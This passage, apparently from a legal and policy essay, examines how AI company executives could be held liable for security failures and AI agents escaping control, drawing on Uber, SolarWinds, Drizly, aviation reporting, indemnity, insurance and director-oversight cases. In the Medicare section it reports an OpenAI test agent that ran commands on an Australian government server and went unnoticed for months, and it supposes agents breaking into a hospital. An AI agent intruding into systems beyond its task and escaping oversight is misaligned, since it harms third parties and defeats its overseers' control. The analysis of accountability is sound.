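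In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony. Neither charge depended on how good Uber's security was. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* reports Orrick's warning that later offenders should expect time in custody. The judge also asked why nobody had charged Kalanick, whom he considered "at least as culpable".

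Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement had retroactively made the hackers' access lawful. Judge McKeown rejected this in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), because access is lawful only if the hacker has permission when he gets in. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026).

Prosecutors would struggle to bring the same charges against the head of an AI company. Misprision requires a felony, and when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers by itself, there may be no human who committed one. The obstruction charge required an investigation already under way. Another federal crime covers falsifying records to obstruct an expected investigation, but a chief executive who stays silent without falsifying anything does not commit it.

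The appeal does help prosecutors in one respect. As McKeown explains, someone who wilfully causes a company to break its duty to disclose can be guilty even if he had no such duty himself. If Congress made it a crime for an AI company to hide an escape, prosecutors could therefore charge the executive who ordered the company to stay silent.

### The security chief's own warnings

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in its updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown.

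In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds and its security chief, Brown. He rejected the SEC's attempt to treat weak cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls, which would have let the agency punish the poor security itself. But he allowed a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website that praised its security. According to The Stack's *Court sustains fraud charges against SolarWinds CISO over materially misleading security statement*, engineers and sometimes Brown had warned internally about the risks. The law firm Parker Poe (2024) quotes the judge's view that, given Brown's job, "the only rational inference" was that he knew of the problems.

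The claim never went to trial. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the whole case. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency was using its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement to dismiss does not explain what had changed. The SEC never proved its allegations, so the ruling shows only that they could amount to fraud if true.

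Brown's case should worry the head of security in Case A, who warned in writing that the weights were poorly protected. If he had also approved a public claim that they were safe, his memo would be evidence against him. The sensible response is to refuse to approve the claim, but someone afraid of liability might instead stop putting warnings in writing.

### An order that follows the chief executive

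The FTC came closest to punishing an executive for the breach itself in the case of James Cory Rellas, who ran Drizly, an alcohol delivery company. In 2020 a hacker stole the personal information of about 2.5 million Drizly customers. The FTC alleged that the company and Rellas had heard about security problems two years earlier and failed to act. In its complaint, the FTC called Rellas "responsible for this failure" because he neither put reasonable security in place nor properly delegated the job. He had hired senior people for finance, law and marketing, but not for security.

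Rellas paid no fine. The order that the FTC finalised in January 2023 requires him to set up a security programme at any later company that collects data on more than 25,000 people and where he is majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security, according to Compliance Chief 360's *FTC Slams Drizly for Data Security Failures Following Data Breach*. The obligation lasts ten years, and he could face civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

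Christine Wilson, one of the agency's commissioners, opposed naming him. Farella Braun + Martel's *Cybersecurity Regulation* reports her point that the order does not cover a new company whose owners stop him from spending enough on security. The majority responded to the broader complaint that chief executives have many other things to attend to by writing that running a big company is "not an excuse to subordinate legal duties" (quoted in CyberScoop).

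Rellas closely resembles the chief executive in Case A, since both heard about a weakness and did not fix it before a theft. An order like the one against Rellas would not deter a man who stood to gain $20 million from an early launch, because it only requires him to do at his next company what he should have done at the last one. It would help the next company's customers somewhat, though, and an agency can impose it without proving a crime.

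### Testing the pattern

Other American cases mostly fit this pattern. Axios' *FTC targets Drizly CEO in proposed order following 2020 data breach* (2022) notes that the FTC rarely names individuals in data security cases and more often does so in cases of fraud and misleading advertising. The FTC did name Scott Zuckerman, whose company SpyFone sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones. It accused him and the company of misrepresenting their security and their response to a breach, among other things. Even Drizly had publicly claimed to protect its customers' data properly.

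Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* calls Rellas the first executive whom the FTC held personally liable for such failures, but an earlier order complicates that claim. The order, from a 2019 settlement over the paid-survey website ClixSense, covers any business that the site's operator, James Grago, controls and that collects consumers' information. Sunstein's *Twenty Years Under the Microscope* explains that such a business must have a full security programme and must not misrepresent its security. ClixSense was a small business that Grago ran himself, so the case is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat the head of a large company.

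The better counterexamples come from abroad. British regulators fined TSB's technology chief for poor oversight without accusing him of lying. In 2020 a South Korean court fined a travel agency's privacy officer 10 million won, less than $10,000, after hackers stole customers' details. In 2023 a Finnish court gave Ville Tapio, the former head of a chain of psychotherapy clinics, a three-month suspended sentence for failing to protect patient records, which a blackmailer stole. He appealed, so the trial judgment is not a firm precedent.

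Authorities sometimes punish individuals for the loss itself, but lightly. One reason they punish concealment more heavily is that lies are easier to prove. A false statement was made by a particular person on a particular date, while bad security usually results from many people's decisions over years. American federal law also has no general crime of guarding data badly. The lighter penalties are therefore poor evidence that executives who carelessly lose data deserve to go unpunished.

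### What pilots report

The main objection to harsh penalties for losing a system is that people who fear prison will hide incidents, and nobody can fix a danger they don't know about. Aviation has dealt with this problem the longest.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead and removing the names from them. The FAA agreed not to suspend or fine a pilot who reported an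 accidental violation within ten days, as long as it involved no crime or crash.

Denmark changed its rules for air traffic controllers in 2001, making reports confidential and protecting those who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents cannot have increased that much, so controllers must have left many unreported before. But Denmark also made it an offence not to report, so the protection may not explain the whole increase.

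A Dutch prosecution seems to have had the opposite effect. In December 1998 controllers in Amsterdam cleared a Delta jet for take-off in poor visibility while a tug was pulling a jumbo jet across the runway. The Delta pilot stopped in time and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged three controllers, but the courts imposed no punishment. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, writes that controllers' incident reports then fell by half. That is one country's experience, and the controllers filing reports were colleagues of the accused and had an interest in showing that prosecutions were harmful. Still, near misses like this are the sort of event an AI regulator would most like to hear about.

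Aviation's rules do not protect everyone. Under European law, a "just culture" does not punish staff for honest mistakes in keeping with their training, but it does not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. The rules mainly protect pilots, controllers and mechanics, who see the incidents. An airline's chief executive who refuses to pay for repairs has not made the kind of mistake a controller makes, and punishing him need not discourage pilots from reporting incidents. An AI law could likewise protect the engineer who reports that his sandbox failed and still punish the executive who had refused to have it tested.

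That division works less well at the top of an AI company, because the executives control whether an engineer's report goes outside the company. A pilot can send NASA a report without asking the airline, but if an engineer needs the chief executive's approval to tell anyone outside, the chief executive's fear of punishment matters as much as the engineer's.

### What security chiefs fear

Before sentencing Sullivan, Judge Orrick received 186 letters, at least one of them signed by more than 50 security chiefs. Some writers said that a prison sentence would make them afraid to do their jobs. Orrick was not sure that they understood the facts, because the jury had convicted Sullivan of hiding a breach, not of making a hard decision during one. Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the case had persuaded companies to "err on the side of disclosure", The Record reports, though he had reason to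 exaggerate because he was arguing that prison was unnecessary.

Two surveys are consistent with the letters. In one, published by the security company BlackFog in 2024, 70 per cent of security leaders said that stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the job. In the other, from 2023, the security company Bitdefender found that 42 per cent of the security and IT staff it questioned had been told to keep a breach quiet when they knew they should report it, and 30 per cent had kept one quiet. Both companies sell security products, and neither survey measured whether people hid more breaches after Sullivan's conviction.

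Bitdefender's figures also suggest that fear of prison is not the main reason people keep quiet about breaches, since hardly any of these people could have gone to prison for one. Sullivan couldn't have either, and he hid the hack because it would embarrass him and Uber in front of a regulator. An amnesty for careless security would not have removed that motive.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was looking for information about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It read parts of the internal program files, listed others and wrote a small test file, according to Information Age's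 *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed for almost two months, so this was an escape as well as a break-in. By the time it noticed, the company was searching its old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email about a "security vulnerability" sent to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later.

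The agency that runs the site confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. He later complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts. The government set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

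On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports him saying that the company would now notify victims even before it understood what had happened, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

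OpenAI was slow to report the breach, but its conduct does not resemble Sullivan's. Nothing published so far shows anybody there lying about the breach or paying for silence, and the company reported itself. Kwon agreed that the hack "might not have been discovered" otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Slow reporting is not unique to AI companies either. OpenAI took 29 days from the internal write-up to the email. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an official audit's finding that the same Australian agency took 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of its own 165 breaches.

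The case also supports the objection to harsh penalties. Hugging Face announced the July attack itself, but most of the other incidents of 2026 came to light because developers searched their own records. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day on the search. If each discovery could lead to a criminal charge against Altman, the company would have a strong reason to search less thoroughly. Even without such a threat, Google kept quiet about its own agents' break-ins for months.

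### Making silence the worse choice

An executive who thinks only about his own punishment will report an escape if he expects less punishment for reporting it than for hiding it. Suppose he would get a year in prison for the loss if he reported it, and the same year plus an extra term if he hid it and the truth came out. The less likely the truth is to come out, the longer the extra term must be to make him report.

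| Chance that a hidden loss comes out | Extra term needed to make reporting the better choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 year |
| 20% | More than 4 years |
| 5% | More than 19 years |

If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, for example, and hiding the loss adds four years to a one-year sentence, he can expect an average of one year for hiding it, the same as he would get for reporting it. This calculation treats punishment for a reported loss as certain and ignores embarrassment, but it shows why a heavier penalty for concealment is not enough on its own to make leaders report. For a breach like the Medicare one, which might never have come out, the sentence would have to be absurdly long. The stolen weights in Case A could require an even longer one, because the thief has no reason to reveal that he has them.

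A penalty for concealment is still the easiest to apply in Case B. The chief executive made no obvious decision before the agents broke into the hospital's network, but afterwards he has to decide whether to disclose it. If the law gave the company 24 hours to warn the hospital, and he learned of the break-in and told everybody to say nothing, that would be a personal decision made at a known time. A prompt warning would also help the patients, because the hospital's engineers could restore their systems sooner if they knew what had attacked them.

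A carelessly drafted law against hiding an escape would give chief executives another reason not to be told about one, because they can't hide what they don't know. The reporting deadline should start when anyone responsible for security has good grounds to suspect an escape, and the company should pay a fine for missing it. Only people who knew about the escape and meant to keep it secret should go to prison. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied, OpenAI's email about Medicare would have been 26 days late, and a fine on the company would have been a better response than a trial.

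Drafters would also have to deal with the right not to incriminate oneself. American law does not let companies claim that right, so Congress could require the developer to report even if its report led prosecutors to the chief executive. Drivers must similarly stop and give their names after an accident, and the Supreme Court upheld California's version of that rule in 1971.

Credit for prompt reporting encourages honesty by reducing the punishment for executives who report. If the executive's year in prison fell to six months when he reported quickly, the extra term needed to deter him from hiding the breach, at a 20 per cent chance of discovery, would fall from four years to a year and a half. But the discount also weakens the deterrent against skipping safeguards. The chief executive who would gain $20 million by skipping a safeguard installs it because it spares him an expected $40 million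 of punishment for near misses. If he could halve that punishment by reporting them, the safeguard would spare him only $20 million, which is what he would gain by skipping it, and he would have no reason to prefer installing it.

In Case B, little would be lost by offering a discount for reporting, because the evidence against the chief executive is weak anyway, and the offer might give the hospital several more hours. The discount should be smaller if he had refused to pay for a night shift, and it should depend on fixing the problem. In 2007 Southwest Airlines reported under an FAA scheme that it had flown 46 aircraft without compulsory checks for cracks. Reporting normally spared an airline a fine, but Southwest kept flying some of the planes for days, with an inspector's consent. Other inspectors told Congress, and the airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. An AI company that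 reported an escape but left the agents running should likewise lose its discount.

Prosecutors would also have to keep the bargain. A jury convicted Skansen, a British refurbishing company, after it had reported its own bribes. Lawyers who remember that case will hesitate to advise clients to report themselves.

The Southwest inspectors show that whistleblowers make the truth more likely to come out. California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to see the logs would have to rely on more general employment law. Even protected employees may not come forward if they hold valuable shares in the company. The SEC pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the larger penalties it collects, but 10 per cent of California's maximum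 fine of $1 million would be $100,000, which would not tempt many engineers at a leading AI company.

A whistleblower could hardly help the hospital in Case B on the night of the break-in, since agents can do their damage in hours. He would be more useful the month before, if he told a regulator that the company ran agents overnight with nobody watching. After the break-in, he could reveal that the chief executive had heard about an alarm. Fear of being exposed might also stop the chief executive from denying it.

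Outside evaluators would be better placed than a regulator to notice an escape, because they can read the records without waiting for the company to volunteer them. METR's investigators learned a good deal at OpenAI, but they came after the attack, at the company's invitation, and did not assess its safeguards. In Case B, evaluators working on the same terms would mainly provide a better account of what happened that night.

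The evaluators could change the outcome only if they saw alarms as they went off and could telephone the hospital without asking the company. Even then, they might be asleep or think the alarm was minor, as OpenAI's own staff did in June. Their presence would still make a cover-up riskier, as long as the company could not dismiss them for reporting something embarrassing. A developer that chooses its own evaluators and can end their access has too much power over what they report. The law would therefore have to guarantee their access and require them to tell the regulator about any escape.

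## Who pays in the end: suits against directors, indemnities and insurance

A court can order an executive to pay a fine or damages, but someone else may end up paying. His company can reimburse him, which lawyers call indemnification, and an insurer may cover what the company can't. The company can also agree in advance not to claim damages from him for carelessness. These arrangements could defeat an AI law that relied on the threat of financial loss to deter executives. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an employee takes care only because the state could take $100,000 from him after an accident. If his employer had promised to reimburse him, he would be careless.

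### What the company can pay

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, like most large American firms. The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) allows a company to pay an executive's legal costs, damages, settlements and fines when an outsider, such as a patient or a prosecutor, brings the case. The executive must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that he was serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. In a criminal case, he must also have had no reasonable cause to think his conduct unlawful, though a conviction does not by itself rule out payment.

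This is a problem for laws that punish executives without proof of fault, because the less an executive is to blame, the more easily his company can pay his fine. Under these rules, a supermarket president like John Park, who had trusted his staff to deal with the rats, could probably have his company repay his $250 fine.

In Case A, spies copy the weights after the chief executive postpones a security upgrade. He would say he acted for the company's benefit, because the upgrade would have delayed a launch. If a court fined him for breaking a vague duty to be careful, the company could probably pay the fine. But if a statute required that upgrade and the head of security had told him so, he would have had reason to think that postponing it was unlawful, and the company could not pay a criminal fine for him.

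Directors who are not parties to the case, an independent lawyer or the shareholders can decide whether a serving executive qualifies for reimbursement. Florida, for example, wants civil penalties from Sam Altman. If it wins them, OpenAI's other directors could conclude that he acted in good faith and let the company pay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, an entity owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The founders would therefore largely control a shareholder vote on reimbursing one of them, although a separate trust will choose most of the board.

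The company can also pay an executive's lawyers while the case is going on, if he promises to repay the money should he turn out not to qualify for indemnity. If he wins, the company must cover his legal costs. He may therefore spend very little of his own money on a failed prosecution, even if it worries him for years.

The rules are stricter when a director has harmed the company itself. Shareholders can then bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that the company cannot pay the judgment for him in such a suit. If it could, the company would be paying damages to itself.

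### Giving up the claim in advance

In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway wagons, personally liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. Insurance for directors was already becoming expensive and scarce. The next year the state legislature let companies add a charter clause freeing directors from paying damages for carelessness. The bill's synopsis, in *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification* (1986), presents the change as a response to the insurance market.

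Since August 2022, companies have been able to protect officers in the same way, except in derivative suits, according to *Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hole* (2023). The statute, which the law firm Stradley Ronon reproduces, bars companies from waiving liability for disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. The waiver binds only the company and its shareholders, so an injured patient could still sue.

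A chief executive usually sits on the board, but he would be acting as an officer if he postponed an upgrade. Shareholders suing on the company's behalf could therefore claim damages from him for gross negligence. If the charter contained the usual clause limiting directors' liability, they would have to prove at least bad faith to win damages from the other directors.

### What insurance adds

Delaware lets a company buy insurance for its leaders even against liabilities it could not pay for them itself. "Side A" cover is the part of a directors' and officers' policy that pays individuals when the company can't. National Law Review's *Leveraging D&O Insurance for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026) stresses its importance in derivative suits, where the company's power to pay is limited.

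These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but often only after a court's final judgment. An executive accused of deliberate wrongdoing therefore has good reason to settle before then, with the insurer's money. The legal scholars Black, Cheffins and Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American listed companies (those with no management job) had paid damages or settlements out of their own pockets. Most claimants care more about how much they get than about who pays it, but in one of the 13 cases, which followed the accounting fraud at WorldCom, the pension fund leading the investors' suit insisted that former directors give up about a fifth of their net worth.

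Insurers rarely pay criminal fines, and some laws forbid it. California bars insurers from paying fines in criminal cases and in some consumer protection cases that the state brings. But California's rules may not govern the policy of a company based there. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court applied Delaware law to a policy covering the leaders of Dole, a fruit company headquartered in California, and held that insurance could cover even fraud. That case concerned compensation for shareholders, not fines.

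| What the executive owes | Can a Delaware company pay it? | Can an insurer pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal costs | Yes, though he may have to repay them | Usually |
| Damages or a settlement owed to outsiders | Yes, if he acted in good faith | Usually, unless a court finds deliberate wrongdoing |
| Damages owed to the company | No | Usually, with the same exception |
| A regulator's fine | Yes, if he acted in good faith and no rule forbids it | Sometimes, but many policies exclude fines |
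| A criminal fine | Only if he also had no reason to think he was breaking the law | Rarely |

### Insurers back away from AI

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that Berkley introduced the first "absolute" exclusion in 2025, for several specialised kinds of liability insurance. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG and Great American also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

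In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American insurers use, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks insurers may adopt the new wording widely.

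Verisk's exclusions apply to general liability insurance. In directors' and officers' policies, explicit AI exclusions were still rare in July, according to panellists quoted in Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (2026). Fenwick, another law firm, warns that insurers may be narrowing these policies less visibly, by changing definitions.

An executive could still face a claim that neither kind of policy covers. Directors' policies usually exclude bodily injury claims because those fall under general liability insurance, which normally covers executives as well as the company. If injured patients at the hospital in Case B sued the chief executive, the directors' policy might exclude the claim because it involved injuries, and the general liability policy because it involved AI. He would then depend on the company to pay.

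The company might not have enough money to pay. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. They are more afraid of one faulty model causing thousands of claims at once. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If insurers withdraw, executives may take more care because they will have more to lose, but there will be less money to compensate victims.

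### The duty to watch over the company

Directors can be liable to their own company for failing to oversee it. This duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over claims that it had illegally paid doctors for referrals. In 1996 a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning when the company is breaking the law.

To win, shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knowingly neglected their duty. They can show that the board never made a real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that it had one and consciously ignored its reports. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* notes that negligence is not enough, and quotes a judge who called this type of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a claimant.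 For more than 20 years, courts dismissed nearly all such claims.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) improved shareholders' chances in suits against directors. Blue Bell's ice cream had infected people with listeria, and three of them died. Tests had found the bacteria in its factories for years, and managers knew, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of it. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report on food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because safe food was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

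Boeing's shareholders relied on that ruling after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. A judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the full amount to Boeing. None of it went to the victims' families, who had their own claims against the company.

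In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Officers below the chief executive normally have to oversee only their own department, but they must report serious warnings to their superiors. In March the judge dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings they received. Mondaq describes a similar ruling from January 2026, in which the court allowed claims against directors and officers of the estate agency eXp to proceed because the defendants had allegedly failed to act on reports of sexual assault.

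### A board that ignores the memo

Suppose the head of security in Case A sends his memo to the whole board, and the directors never discuss it. Securing the weights is as important to an AI company as food safety was to Blue Bell, so shareholders would have a strong argument that the directors knowingly ignored a warning. If the directors spent an hour on the memo, restricted access to the weights and accepted the remaining risk, the claim would probably fail even if their decision was foolish. If the memo never reached them, shareholders would have to show that the board had made no real attempt to stay informed about security.

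That might be difficult at a company like Anthropic, whose board has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI* (2026). But such a committee makes a warning more likely to reach the directors, who then can't say they didn't know.

Cases about hacking are less encouraging for shareholders. SolarWinds shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the company was hacked. A Delaware judge dismissed the claim in 2022. He thought the directors' oversight had been poor but not in bad faith, and he stressed that successful oversight claims had usually involved companies that broke the law, whereas SolarWinds was the victim of a crime. Shareholders in Case A would have a stronger claim if the company had promised the upgrade in its published safety framework, because ignoring the framework would break California's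 SB 53.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) noted in May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Shareholders have since brought related suits elsewhere. The complaint against Google's parent company described in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) is about copyright and biometric data, so it is unlikely to establish much about AI systems escaping control.

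A derivative suit fits Case A better than most of the other remedies do. The theft may have no outside victim, but the company has lost control of its most valuable secret, so it has a loss to recover. In Case B, the company could recover what it had paid in fines and compensation, but the patients would get nothing from the suit.

Another obstacle for shareholders is that the board normally decides whether the company should sue anyone. They must first ask the board to act, or persuade the court that too few directors could judge the matter impartially. A board independent enough to judge the chief executive fairly can therefore decide not to sue him.

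Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct against those of shareholders. Delaware law lets only shareholders, not the people affected, enforce that duty. In a listed company, those shareholders need a stake of at least 2 per cent or $2 million, whichever is less.

Companies can also choose which state's corporate law applies to them by incorporating elsewhere. The law firm Hinshaw lists moves from Delaware to Nevada and Texas among the main trends of 2025. Nevada makes directors and officers liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. Texas lets listed companies bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than 3 per cent of the shares, a threshold of $30 billion at a trillion-dollar company.

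### Thirteen trillion yen

The largest award against company leaders for a safety failure followed the Fukushima disaster. Forty-eight TEPCO shareholders sued its former executives for failing to protect the plant from the tsunami. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion, according to Fortune (2022). Three were the men the criminal courts acquitted, and the fourth was Masataka Shimizu, a former president. CNIC's *News Watch* explains that they had to pay TEPCO itself, not the people who had lost their homes.

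The District Court found that the executives should have acted on the government body's earthquake assessment, and that making the important rooms watertight would probably have prevented the worst of the accident. The damages reflected what TEPCO had to spend on dismantling the reactors, cleaning up and compensating residents.

Nobody expected the four men to pay the full award. If each had owned a billion yen, together they could have paid 0.03 per cent of it. Because people can't pay more than they own (the "judgment-proof problem"), an award that size deters no better than a much smaller one, but the public can see from it how much damage the court thinks the men did.

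On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, holding that the tsunami had not been foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The court found that the experts' long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

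The two courts disagreed about how certain a warning has to be, although both applied civil law to the same evidence. An executive in 2008 could not have known which view would win.

### Bankers with something to lose

The best evidence that executives take fewer risks when their own wealth is at stake comes from nineteenth-century New England. A wife's property had traditionally passed to her husband, so his creditors could take it. States then passed laws that let married women keep their own property. A banker who married after his state's law came into force had less to lose if his bank failed than one who had married before it.

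Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared banks run by these two groups between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age, but the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen most, which suggests that reduced liability was the cause.

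Koudijs and colleagues also tested whether liability made bankers too timid to finance expensive new machines for local businesses. Using census records on about 1,000 manufacturers, they found that firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam power, but the bankers' marriage dates made no difference. Steam power was a proven technology by 1870, however, so we can infer little from this about whether liability would discourage riskier inventions.

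Shareholders' liability seems to affect risk as well. Until the 1930s, many American bank shareholders had double liability. If the bank failed, someone who owned shares with a face value of $1,000 could lose them and owe up to another $1,000. Aldunate, Jenter, Korteweg and Koudijs, in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks in neighbouring states with different rules during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into serious trouble 29 per cent more often than those whose shareholders had greater liability. An earlier study by the economist Richard Grossman, however, found that double liability reduced risk in calm periods but not when financial trouble was widespread.

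These results show that people respond when they could lose their own money, but AI executives' situation differs from that of the New England bankers. A banker could lose his house through a few ordinary bad loans, and he had no directors' insurance. The closest equivalent for a salaried AI executive would be a penalty for near misses, with nobody else allowed to pay it on the executive's behalf.

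The sums are also far larger. In the earlier example, a trillion-dollar company declines to spend $20 billion a year on a safeguard because it protects only $5 billion a year of the company's own value. If shareholders had to pay another trillion dollars after a catastrophe, the safeguard would be worth $10 billion a year to them, which is still less than it costs. A founder with $100 billion in shares could not pay another $100 billion once those shares were worthless.

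### Penalties that are harder to pass on

A legislature can forbid anyone but the fined executive to pay the fine. Britain's FCA does not let firms pay or insure the fines it imposes on their staff. New South Wales made it a crime in 2020 to insure anyone against fines under its workplace safety law. A company could still get round a ban by giving the executive a large bonus the following year. Regulators can look for such payments, but a bonus is hard to challenge if the company gives another reason for it, such as leadership in a difficult period.

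Clawbacks require executives to return pay they have already received. Since 2023, companies listed in America have had to recover bonuses based on incorrect accounts, even from executives who did nothing wrong, and are barred from reimbursing them. A similar rule for AI could apply automatically after a near miss, without a conviction.

The clawback would have to take more than the executive gained. Skipping a safeguard earns the salaried chief executive in the earlier example $20 million and raises his chance of a near miss that year from 10 to 30 per cent. If a near miss cost him only the $20 million, he would still have a 70 per cent chance of keeping it, so he would skip the safeguard. To remove his reason for skipping it, the clawback would also have to take at least $70 million of his other pay. Because it would apply even to executives who had installed every safeguard, they too would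 have a reason to hide near misses.

Regulators can combine these penalties. In 2020 an American banking regulator banned John Stumpf, the former head of Wells Fargo, from the industry for life and fined him $17.5 million, after employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank had already cancelled or taken back about $69 million of his pay, and American rules prevented the bank from paying the fine for him. Stumpf's case is a better model for AI than Carlos Abarca's fine of £81,620, although the ban came more than three years after the scandal.

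An executive must serve his own prison sentence, though the company can pay his lawyers through the last appeal and rehire him afterwards. Prison also requires the highest standard of proof, and Korean judges suspend most of the prison sentences they impose under the country's accident law. A regulator can ban an executive from his job on less evidence, and insurance can't restore the job he loses.

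A founder who controls the votes could resign as chief executive, choose his successor and keep deciding what the company builds. A ban on holding office would then do little to reduce his control, so an AI law would also have to stop him from voting his shares or giving instructions to the people who run the company.
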